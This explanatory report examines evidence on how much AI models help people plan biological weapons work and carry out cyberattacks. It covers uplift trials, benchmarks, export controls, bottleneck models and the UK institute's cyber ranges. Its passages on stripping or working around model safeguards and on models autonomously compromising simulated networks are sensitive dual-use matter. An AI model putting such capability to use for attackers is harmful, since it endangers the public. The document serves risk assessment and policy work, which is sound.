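Anthropic ran a trial of this kind on Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, describes the design. Groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through two contracting firms, had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

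Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the control group, and their plans contained far fewer critical failures (mistakes that would ruin the project). But Anthropic judged that its new models still made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors," according to The Stack.

Claude Opus 4 was a much stronger model than GPT-4, which probably explains part of the difference from 2024. But the tasks, participants and marking also differed, so the three trials can't be treated as a single trend. All three also measured what participants wrote.

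### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of how well novices could do hands-on laboratory work. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and chatbots.

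Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff taught them only safety, so they had to find out for themselves how to do five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus, which was harmless.

The chatbot group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These initially included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available on day 28. The companies' safety classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous conversations, were off. For the control group, the researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries at the top of search results.

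Staff knew participants only by codes and nicknames such as Wise Wolf. Two couriers who took no part in the marking collected the samples, and staff put the groups' samples in mixed order before measuring them. Hong and colleagues also registered their measures of success in advance, so they could not pick a favourable one afterwards.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent).

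### What nine successes can rule out

If chatbots made no difference, the chatbot group would still get four or more of those nine successes by chance about three times in four. So the trial gives no evidence, on this measure, that chatbots helped, but it does not rule out that they did.

The chatbot group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's. Hong and colleagues give this ratio a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The method for calculating such an interval would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the trial. At the lower end, chatbots would cut a novice's chance of success by three-quarters. At the upper end, they would multiply it by 2.6, raising the internet group's 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent. The main result is consistent with both, though a biosecurity official would react very differently to each. If two more people with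 chatbots had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. When they planned the trial, the researchers assumed that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the chatbot group would finish. Biologists and expert forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12 and 27 per cent for the two groups. Because the tasks turned out to be so hard, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and would have missed a true tripling about one time in four.

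Partial progress is more informative. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 stages and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the chatbot group than of the comparison group reached the stage. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of the chatbot group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the comparison group, and did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just misses statistical significance if the 25 people who dropped out or attended too little are counted as failures, and reaches it if they are excluded. That is a good reason not to treat significance as the dividing line between an effect and no effect.

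After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that chatbots multiply success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight because it was not preregistered, but it agrees with the results for the separate stages. The results suggest that chatbots of mid-2025 gave novices only modest help.

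The trial also leaves out some of the problems a real attacker would face. Staff supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, published a co-author's reflections on the trial. Several people who had expected a large effect lowered their estimates of the current risk. The co-author also values the trial for measuring how often novices succeed without a chatbot, which people had previously only guessed at. That baseline will make it easier to interpret a later trial that finds, say, an uplift of 15 percentage points.

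### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

Hong and colleagues offered two explanations for the small effect. Novices may lack the background to spot a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question, and a text conversation may be a poor way to teach manual skill. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. If these explanations are right, what novices mainly lack is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, and more capable chatbots would help them gain it only slowly.

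Researchers from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and from RAND then reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat records. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) covers the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and the right way to join them, a puzzle that can be solved at a desk, before starting the hands-on work. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the chatbot group had asked for the right materials and only 12 went on to succeed, which made the hands-on work look very hard.

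But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people who requested materials used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded. Twelve of them did, a success rate of 41 per cent rather than the 21 per cent that the first count implied.

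The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers, so a novice with perfect advice would not necessarily succeed 41 per cent of the time. Still, many failures that had looked like clumsiness came from bad advice that nobody caught. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions much better. If they are right, the barrier measured in the 2025 trial was already falling when the researchers wrote up their results.

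Other SecureBio scientists doubt that hands-on skill was ever a single barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) place laboratory skills on a scale. A beginner learns to handle samples cleanly in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can follow a long procedure reliably after weeks or months. Learning to work out why an experiment failed in a way no manual describes takes years. They argue that the simplest route to harm needs only the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience is weak protection.

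The Active Site results partly support this. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. But only about one novice in seventeen completed the three core tasks in eight weeks of paid half-days in a stocked laboratory. Novices may learn individual basic skills quickly but take a long time to combine them.

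### Whether written tests predict laboratory success

In February 2026, the same month as the laboratory trial, a second team published a trial done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts who used only the internet were available for four of the sets, and novices with chatbots outscored the experts on three of those four.

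The two trials seem to contradict each other, and the dispute is over which to believe. *Novice Uplift?* points out that the fourfold increase starts from a low base. Accuracy rose from 5 to 17 per cent, so novices with chatbots still got most answers wrong. (Those figures give a ratio of about 3.4, and the published multiple presumably depends on how the researchers averaged over people and tasks.) It adds that nobody in the trial did any laboratory work.

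The wider complaint concerns benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers run on each new model without human participants. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but the laboratory trial that followed found little effect on novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities because experts write the questions in technical language that a beginner would not use. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that models now score close to the maximum on most published biology benchmarks. It suspects that one widely used set is a poor measure of practical laboratory knowledge because its makers designed it mainly to help models forget hazardous facts.

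A practical argument for written tests is that laboratory trials are slow and expensive. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which developers launched four leading models. METR proposes that companies keep using benchmarks for each model while researchers run large trials about twice a year to check what the benchmarks mean. METR also says benchmarks have become less useful. When models did worse than experts, a low score was decent evidence that a model could not help much. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, and nearly all scores are now high.

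Some evidence links writing laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, to carrying out the work. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on writing these protocols. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that a chatbot made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as the internet alone did, and the institute tested this in a real laboratory. The institute also reported that novices with a chatbot can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but that finding, as stated, has no internet-only group for comparison. Such a group matters because some novices in the Active Site trial succeeded without any chatbot.

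*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot with a control group at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Staff with no laboratory experience tried to get a common bacterium to produce a harmless test substance. Some of them used a reasoning model, a chatbot that works through a problem in steps before answering. The chatbot users did somewhat better, but with about ten people in total, the difference is very weak evidence by itself.

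Newer benchmarks try to resemble real laboratory work more closely. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes OpenAI's benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks, which uses raw data because the tidy charts in published papers leave out the failed experiments and blurry images that scientists see every day. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning DNA work, states that it does not measure whether a model improves results in the lab.

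Written tests and laboratory trials do not contradict each other if they measure different steps in the same process. Someone who cannot get a workable plan from a chatbot is unlikely to carry one out, so a written test can show that planning is still an obstacle, but not that the remaining steps are easy.

### Safeguards on and safeguards off

Researchers also disagree about which version of a chatbot to test. RAND's participants in 2024 used public versions and ran into refusals. OpenAI gave its biologists a research version with weaker restrictions, Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards, and Active Site's models ran without safety classifiers.

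Testing a model with its safeguards on can badly understate what it can do. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested whether seven leading models could choose and run specialist biology software. Closed models often refused questions that mentioned a dangerous virus, so a low score could reflect either a lack of ability or a refusal. An attacker can get a model's full ability by finding a way around the refusals or, if the model is open-weight, by stripping out its safeguards, which is cheap and easy.

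The public, however, uses the version with safeguards on. If those safeguards work, a trial with them off exaggerates how much the product adds to the risk. How often they work is an open question. Scale Labs, which ran the computer-based trial with SecureBio, reported that refusals did not seem to hinder participants much.

Both versions of the experiment are useful. A company deciding whether it needs safeguards has to know what the model can do without them, and a regulator judging the released product wants to know what gets past them. People go wrong when they use one result to answer the other question, for example by citing a modest uplift from a chatbot that keeps refusing as evidence that the technology is harmless.

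Even with the safeguards off, a trial may not reveal a model's full ability, because participants also have to draw it out. In the computer-based trial, the chatbots working alone often beat the novices using them. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of the chatbot group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment is often the best way to ask what went wrong. But participants who used the chatbots more did no better at the cell task, so it is unclear how much practice with chatbots would have helped.

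The internet baseline is also getting harder to justify. To create a control group, Active Site had to block chatbots and AI search summaries, which are now part of the internet ordinary people use. An internet without them is still the right baseline for measuring what chatbots as a whole have added, but not for measuring what a new model adds to existing ones.

### Newer models and trained biologists

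A novice who can do a little more is still a long way from making a weapon, so developers have moved towards testing people with training. In April 2026 Anthropic reported trials of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the general public, with biologists who had doctorates. The biologists wrote detailed protocols for recreating a virus. Those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet.

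According to *Section 2* of the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests, users of Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures per protocol. Users of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and users of the still older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be worse at biology than Opus 4.5, so its higher failure count gives some idea of how much results vary by chance in small trials. No participant produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial on planning a catastrophic attack, no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed.

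| Trial | Models | Participants | Task | Result against the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2024 | Two public chatbots of 2023 | 36, in teams of three | Written attack plan | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written answers | 0.25 to 0.88 points higher out of 10, not significant |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Written acquisition plan | About 2.5 times the score |
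| Los Alamos pilot, December 2025 | A reasoning model | About 10 novices | One laboratory procedure | Somewhat better, not significant |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | Leading models of mid-2025 | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2 per cent finished, against 6.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | Several leading models | Novices | Eight sets of computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
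| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Biologists with doctorates | Written virology protocol | 0.64 against 0.37 |

No trial in the table put trained biologists in a laboratory, and none tested models released after April 2026 on people. The evidence on those models is mainly the developers' own judgements. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, says that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also says, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The company reached the same view of Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

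In a review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to run more tests with human participants and to commission independent risk assessments. This is reasonable because the reassurance now depends mostly on the judgement that a model cannot replace an expert, which has much less experimental evidence behind it than the judgement about novices.

The little public evidence of actual misuse also points to people with training. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a physician's account, describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported a weapon. Five cases noticed by one company are not a representative sample, and they would not include a novice who gave up after a week. Still, novices with chatbots, the focus of most early trials, may not be the people to worry about most.

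### Which bottleneck AI relieves

"Expert knowledge" covers several things that a chatbot might supply. The trials give much stronger support for treating some of these as possibly new than others.

Facts are the weakest candidate for what is new about chatbots. Textbooks and journals had already made them easy to find, and the 2024 trials, which mostly tested whether people could find and arrange information, showed no clear gain from chatbots over a web search. Chatbots do save time. In the Active Site trial, the chatbot group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but it requested the right materials about as often.

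Tailored troubleshooting is the strongest candidate for a qualitatively new feature. A search engine returns what somebody wrote for a general reader, whereas a chatbot can look at one person's failed experiment and suggest a cause, as a supervisor would. This used to require access to an expert, which is the kind of constraint the definition refers to. The UK institute found models significantly more helpful than people with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments. The Active Site evidence on this point is poor because the advice was so often wrong in 2025, but Rodriguez and colleagues give reason to expect better from the models of 2026. None of this yet shows that the constraint has gone. That would require novices or half-trained people to complete the whole chain often enough that nobody could rely on them failing.

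Chatbots have helped least with hands-on skill. They can describe a movement, but people in the trial preferred to watch someone make it. Chatbots may still shorten the practice a learner needs by catching mistakes earlier. The best evidence of that so far is the six days that chatbot users saved on the cell task.

Planning by agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using other software, is the newest candidate and the hardest to test against a baseline, because nobody did it before. The expertise needed to run specialist design software used to help keep amateurs from using it. The RAND researchers found that all seven models they tested could name suitable software for a stated purpose, with many scoring near 80 per cent, but the models did worse when the question was part of a realistic project. Most could operate the two programs in the test, though not reliably.

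Agents also have trouble deciding what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five agents the records from 20 real research projects in drug discovery and genomics, each cut off just before the scientists chose their next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. They read the earlier results well but rarely picked the right next step, although a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge. In October 2026 EconoTimes reported a similar pattern in the UK institute's tests, where models were better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete one DNA design task from start to finish.

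OpenAI has begun testing whether AI agents could do laboratory work without human hands. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms, operate the instruments and recover from its own mistakes. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result. Two experts in pandemic science also tried to draw ideas for new threats out of an unrestricted version of the model, and judged it weak at combining known biology into anything novel.

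The simulation assumed a well-equipped, highly automated facility. If agents become good at this work, manual skill will matter less as a barrier and access to such a facility will matter more. The owner of an automated laboratory can ask customers who they are and what they want to make.

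## Hacking tools: from the control of intrusion software to AI agents

The biology trials could test only parts of the work, with harmless materials. Hacking is easier to study because a researcher can build an imitation of a company's network, let an AI model attack it from start to finish, and delete it afterwards. The evidence is therefore clearer, and it has changed quickly. In early 2024 a careful analysis concluded that freely available AI models added little risk in one important part of hacking, but by the end of 2026 most of its reasons no longer held.

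Governments had tried to control hacking tools ten years earlier. As with encryption, the problem was that attackers and defenders use much the same tools.

### Spyware and the 2013 definition

In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that European companies were selling governments software that secretly took over phones and laptops. Activists in Bahrain had received FinFisher, made by the British-German firm Gamma, and attackers had used software from the Milan company Hacking Team against Moroccan journalists. In December 2013 the 41 member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement added such products to its list of dual-use goods. The members then had to write the list into their own laws.

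The drafters controlled equipment and programs specially designed to create, deliver, operate or communicate with "intrusion software", as well as the "technology" (in export law, technical know-how) for developing it. They defined intrusion software but did not control it, since controlling it would have made anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone an exporter.

To count as intrusion software, a program had to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or alter data, or divert another program from its normal course so that the other program carried out instructions from outside.

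FinFisher fits this description, but so does the demonstration program a security researcher writes to prove that a flaw is real. Software makers often doubt a reported flaw until someone shows them that it can be exploited, and a convincing demonstration has to get past a protection and make the program do something it should not. A researcher who explains the demonstration to a software maker abroad is exporting know-how for developing intrusion software. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to find weak points by breaking into their systems, also rely on programs that produce such software.

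The definition described how spyware works but did not mention what made the software dangerous, which was who bought it and whether the device's owner had agreed to its use.

### The American draft and the rewrite

The EU put the new controls into force at the end of 2014 with little public argument. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a much stricter draft rule. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and officials would normally have refused one for products that used *zero-days*, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. American law also treats telling a foreign colleague about controlled technology as an export to that person's country, even if both work in the same US office. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences.

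The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and withdrew the draft that summer to rewrite it. In 2016 the American government asked the other Wassenaar members to reopen the text. By then the controls were affecting legitimate work. Japan's version of the rule had led Hewlett-Packard to pull out of a 2015 contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for finding flaws that the organisers then report to the manufacturers.

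The effect on spyware sellers was less obvious. In July 2015 somebody stole and published Hacking Team's internal files, which showed sales to governments with poor human rights records. Italy had adopted the controls and had then given the company a broad licence covering dozens of countries, which it withdrew in 2016 after the scandal. The definition had covered Hacking Team's product all along, so the outcome depended on how willing officials were to refuse a licence.

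In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted the exchange of know-how for responding to a cyberattack and for *vulnerability disclosure*, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it. They also narrowed the software controls, which no longer covered programs that merely communicated with intrusion software and now referred to "command and control" of it.

The United States finally adopted its own rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. Companies may export most cybersecurity products to most countries without a licence. They generally need one to sell to governments in a group of countries that includes China and Russia, and they always need one if they have reason to know that the buyer will use the product on a system without its owner's permission. The American rule therefore depended on the customer and the use, as the encryption rules had since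 2000.

The Wassenaar list still covers only products "specially designed" for the purpose, which probably leaves out general-purpose AI models. Tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that this is a real gap, because a model can become good at hacking without being designed for it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working independently.

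### Splitting an attack into steps

Whether that gap matters depends on what a model adds to an attack. A hacker has to find a target, get in, move around inside, avoid notice and take or damage something. *Bottleneck analysis* means splitting an attack into such steps, estimating the chance of success or the cost at each, and looking for the step that AI changes.

Suppose an attack has four steps. An attacker has an even chance of completing each of the first three and a 1 per cent chance of completing the last. Multiplying these four chances gives the chance that the whole attack works.

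| | Chance at each step | Chance that the attack works |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.01 | 0.125% |
| AI helps with one easy step | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.01 | 0.225% |
| AI makes all three easy steps certain | 1, 1, 1, 0.01 | 1% |
| AI helps with the hard step | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.25% |

A tool that raises the chance of success at the hard step from 1 to 10 per cent helps the attacker more than one that performs the other three steps perfectly. Doubling the chance at any step doubles the overall chance, but the hard step has more room to improve. Its 1 per cent chance can rise a hundredfold, while the even chance at each of the other steps can at most double.

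The bottleneck can also move. If AI raised the hard step's chance of success to 0.9, the attack would work about 11 per cent of the time, and the three steps that hardly mattered before would become the main obstacles.

The calculation assumes that each attempt takes the same resources. If AI improved none of the steps but let the attacker try ten targets with the resources now needed for one, the chance of at least one success would rise from 0.125 to about 1.24 per cent, nearly as much as with the tenfold improvement in the hard step. Volume matters more in hacking than in biology, because an attacker loses little when an attack on one company fails and can move on to the next. A finding that AI gives hackers only speed and scale is therefore not very reassuring.

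### Google DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They argued that the main danger of AI in hacking is that it could greatly reduce the scarce expert labor that some stages of an attack have required. Finding a single zero-day, for example, can take an expert months, and the need for such labor has kept complex attacks in the hands of well-funded groups.

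The team studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and picked seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware. To find the bottlenecks, it combined records of real break-ins with a survey in which experts estimated the share of resources each phase took in past attacks. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10 per cent of the attack's total resources, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The team then tested a model on 50 unpublished hacking puzzles that required the skills needed in those phases.

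The model tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50 puzzles, including one of the 12 hard ones. It solved 6 per cent of those on exploiting flaws and 40 per cent of those on avoiding detection and hiding the attacker's identity, skills that other evaluations had mostly ignored. Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that AI at the time made attackers faster and let them do more, but did not give them breakthrough abilities.

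That was a fair reading of the results, but the test probably understated the model's ability. The model could issue only 30 commands per puzzle, and many of its failures were small typing errors in long sequences, which developers were likely to fix. The method has remained more useful than the result because it shows which scores to watch.

### Starting from a world without AI

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published models that try to express the added risk in dollars. The method, by Murray and colleagues, first estimates the damage attackers would do with little or no AI by multiplying four numbers: how many groups attempt a type of attack, how often each tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Experts then estimate how much AI changes each number.

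Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack and found that the AI of the time raised the expected damage above the baseline for seven of them. AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals, or the reverse, and no single one of the four numbers accounted for most of the increase. Even so, if AI raised each of the four by half, which might look modest in any one test, the expected damage would be about five times as high.

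The estimates are weak. Nine security experts supplied them for only one of the nine attacks, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight, the researchers had language models simulate experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The human experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the language models tended to give lower figures. The report advises readers not to base decisions on the exact numbers. Its baselines are more useful because anyone who doubts a result can see which number to dispute.

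### Whole attacks on simulated networks

DeepMind's puzzles tested one skill at a time, but a real attack requires dozens of steps in a row, and the attacker has to recover from mistakes. To test whether a model can do this, AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that the model has to work through by itself. In one range, The Last Ones, the model has to complete 32 steps to take over a small company's network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

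AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the range. It finished in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview failed on another range, which imitated industrial equipment, but AISI later reported that a newer version had completed both.

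In April, a human expert still looked competitive with the model on cost. Bowley (2026), in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, put the cost of one successful run by the model at $2,900 to $3,500, including failed runs, against $1,750 to $2,625 for an expert who needed 14 hours. AISI's own figure of 20 hours would raise the expert's cost to between $2,500 and $3,800, a range that includes the model's.

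AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that building it took five months and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. In earlier ranges the builders had left a weak route for the model to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that they planted none in this one.

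Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The results support OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical".

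Twelve successes out of 12 is a firm result by the standards of the biology trials. A model with a true success rate of 75 per cent would have about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. At the hourly rates Bowley used, $168 buys roughly one hour of an expert's time. AISI has not published a human result for Zero Energy, so nobody can say how much cheaper the model is than a person at the same task.

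| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Date of first reported solution | April 2026 | December 2026 |
| Weak route planted for the model | Yes | No |
| Automated security controls | No | Yes |
| Security staff watching and responding | No | No |
| Starting point | Inside the network | Partly inside, through a setup error |
| Best model's result | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |

### What a solved range leaves unproven

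Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limits that AISI attached to the December result. Nobody was watching the network, so the test does not show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access after a defender noticed them, or do real damage. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit the public version's help with hacking.

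The setup error matters most for identifying bottlenecks. AISI had given the models more access to internal systems than it intended, so although they had no passwords, they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The test therefore provides little evidence about how hard it is to break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

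In an invented example, a model with a perfect score on the range gains its first foothold in one company out of ten and stays unnoticed in one of every five it enters. Even if it never failed at the steps in between, its attacks would work 2 per cent of the time. If getting in and staying unnoticed turned out to be easy, a model with the same score could succeed close to 100 per cent of the time.

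Some evidence comes from outside the simulations. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in the summer of 2026 models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, describes challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium and 39 per cent of the hard, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category.

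AISI also believes that its tests understate what the models can do. GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different instructions.

### How a finding of low risk expires

Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to two examples, one of which was automated searches for software flaws. In February 2024 they judged that open-weight models added little risk in this area. Attackers had long had programs that searched for flaws automatically, and nobody had shown that criminals were using open models to do it. Closed models were not obviously safer, because looking for flaws is normal work for a security engineer and a company cannot easily tell which customers mean harm. Defenders could also use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

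The sixth step, stating the assumptions, made it possible to check this judgement later. The assumptions were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would spend money on using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved.

Most of the 2026 tests do not directly contradict the verdict, because they concern closed models with their safeguards off, and a criminal cannot download GPT-6.2 Astra. But open models are not far behind. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which put open models roughly seven months behind the leaders on that range. If the gap stayed the same, an open model would solve Zero Energy around the middle of 2027. That is a big assumption, because AISI warned after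 an earlier comparison that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps.

Meanwhile, the leading models began improving faster. AISI measures how long a task models can complete four times out of five, based on the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the length would nearly triple at the older rate and grow nearly sixfold at the newer one.

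The missing evidence of criminal use has also appeared. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise largely to widely available hacking software, originally built for testing defences, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The Wassenaar text depends on the purpose a tool was designed for, but that purpose did not stop attackers from using this software.

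Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, because a company that lets an automated system change its network has to worry about breaking something. Defenders have still been using AI heavily. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month.

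The 2024 conclusion was reasonable for the models of its time but is now out of date. Anyone who cites it today would have to show that its assumptions still hold, and at least two of them look doubtful. The opposite conclusion also needs evidence, and as late as early November officials had seen record numbers of fixes without a matching rise in attacks.

### Old flaws, new attackers

The NCSC has consistently said that AI has not produced new kinds of attack. It said that none of the weaknesses behind the autumn's incidents were new, and that the AI agents' tools gave a typical attacker only capabilities that were already available. This does not necessarily mean that AI has no qualitatively new feature.

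But Richard Horne, who runs the agency, said the danger had grown because attackers could now find and use, on a huge scale, flaws that organisations had "tolerated for far too long". Organisations could tolerate them because exploiting a flaw took a skilled person's time, and there were never enough skilled people to attack every badly maintained server. Many organisations relied on this shortage, though none wrote it into their security policies. If a model can do the work for the price of an hour of an expert's time, that protection is disappearing, even though every attack uses a familiar weakness.

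That protection has not gone entirely. The NCSC still says that basic security measures work, so the organisations that have lost protection because of AI are mainly those that neglected these measures. Lawmakers would miss this if they looked only for new kinds of attack or only at the best-defended targets.

### How long defenders have to patch

Organisations that installed fixes late were also safer when attackers were slow. When a software maker publishes a fix, it reveals the flaw, and attackers race to exploit it before people update. Suppose a company installs updates once a month, so that a new fix waits anything from 0 to 30 days. If attackers need 21 days to turn the announcement into a working attack, the attack will arrive before the fix is installed about 30 per cent of the time. If they need one day, this will happen 97 per cent of the time, and monthly updates will no longer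 be a sensible defence.

AI can speed up both attackers and defenders. Suppose a researcher uses a model to find a serious flaw in software that runs a large share of the world's websites, and reports it privately. The developers publish a fix a week later. Attackers then use their own models to try to exploit the flaw before site owners update.

In this example AI helps the defenders at the start, since the researcher finds the flaw before any criminal does. But it cannot do much about the last step, when thousands of organisations each have to notice the warning, check that the update will not break their site, and install it. Many small sites have nobody responsible for this.

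The bottleneck for defenders is then installing fixes, and finding flaws faster does not speed that up. It may even make the problem worse, because each fix adds a change to check and an announcement that attackers can read. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, according to Martin's report on Horne's warning.

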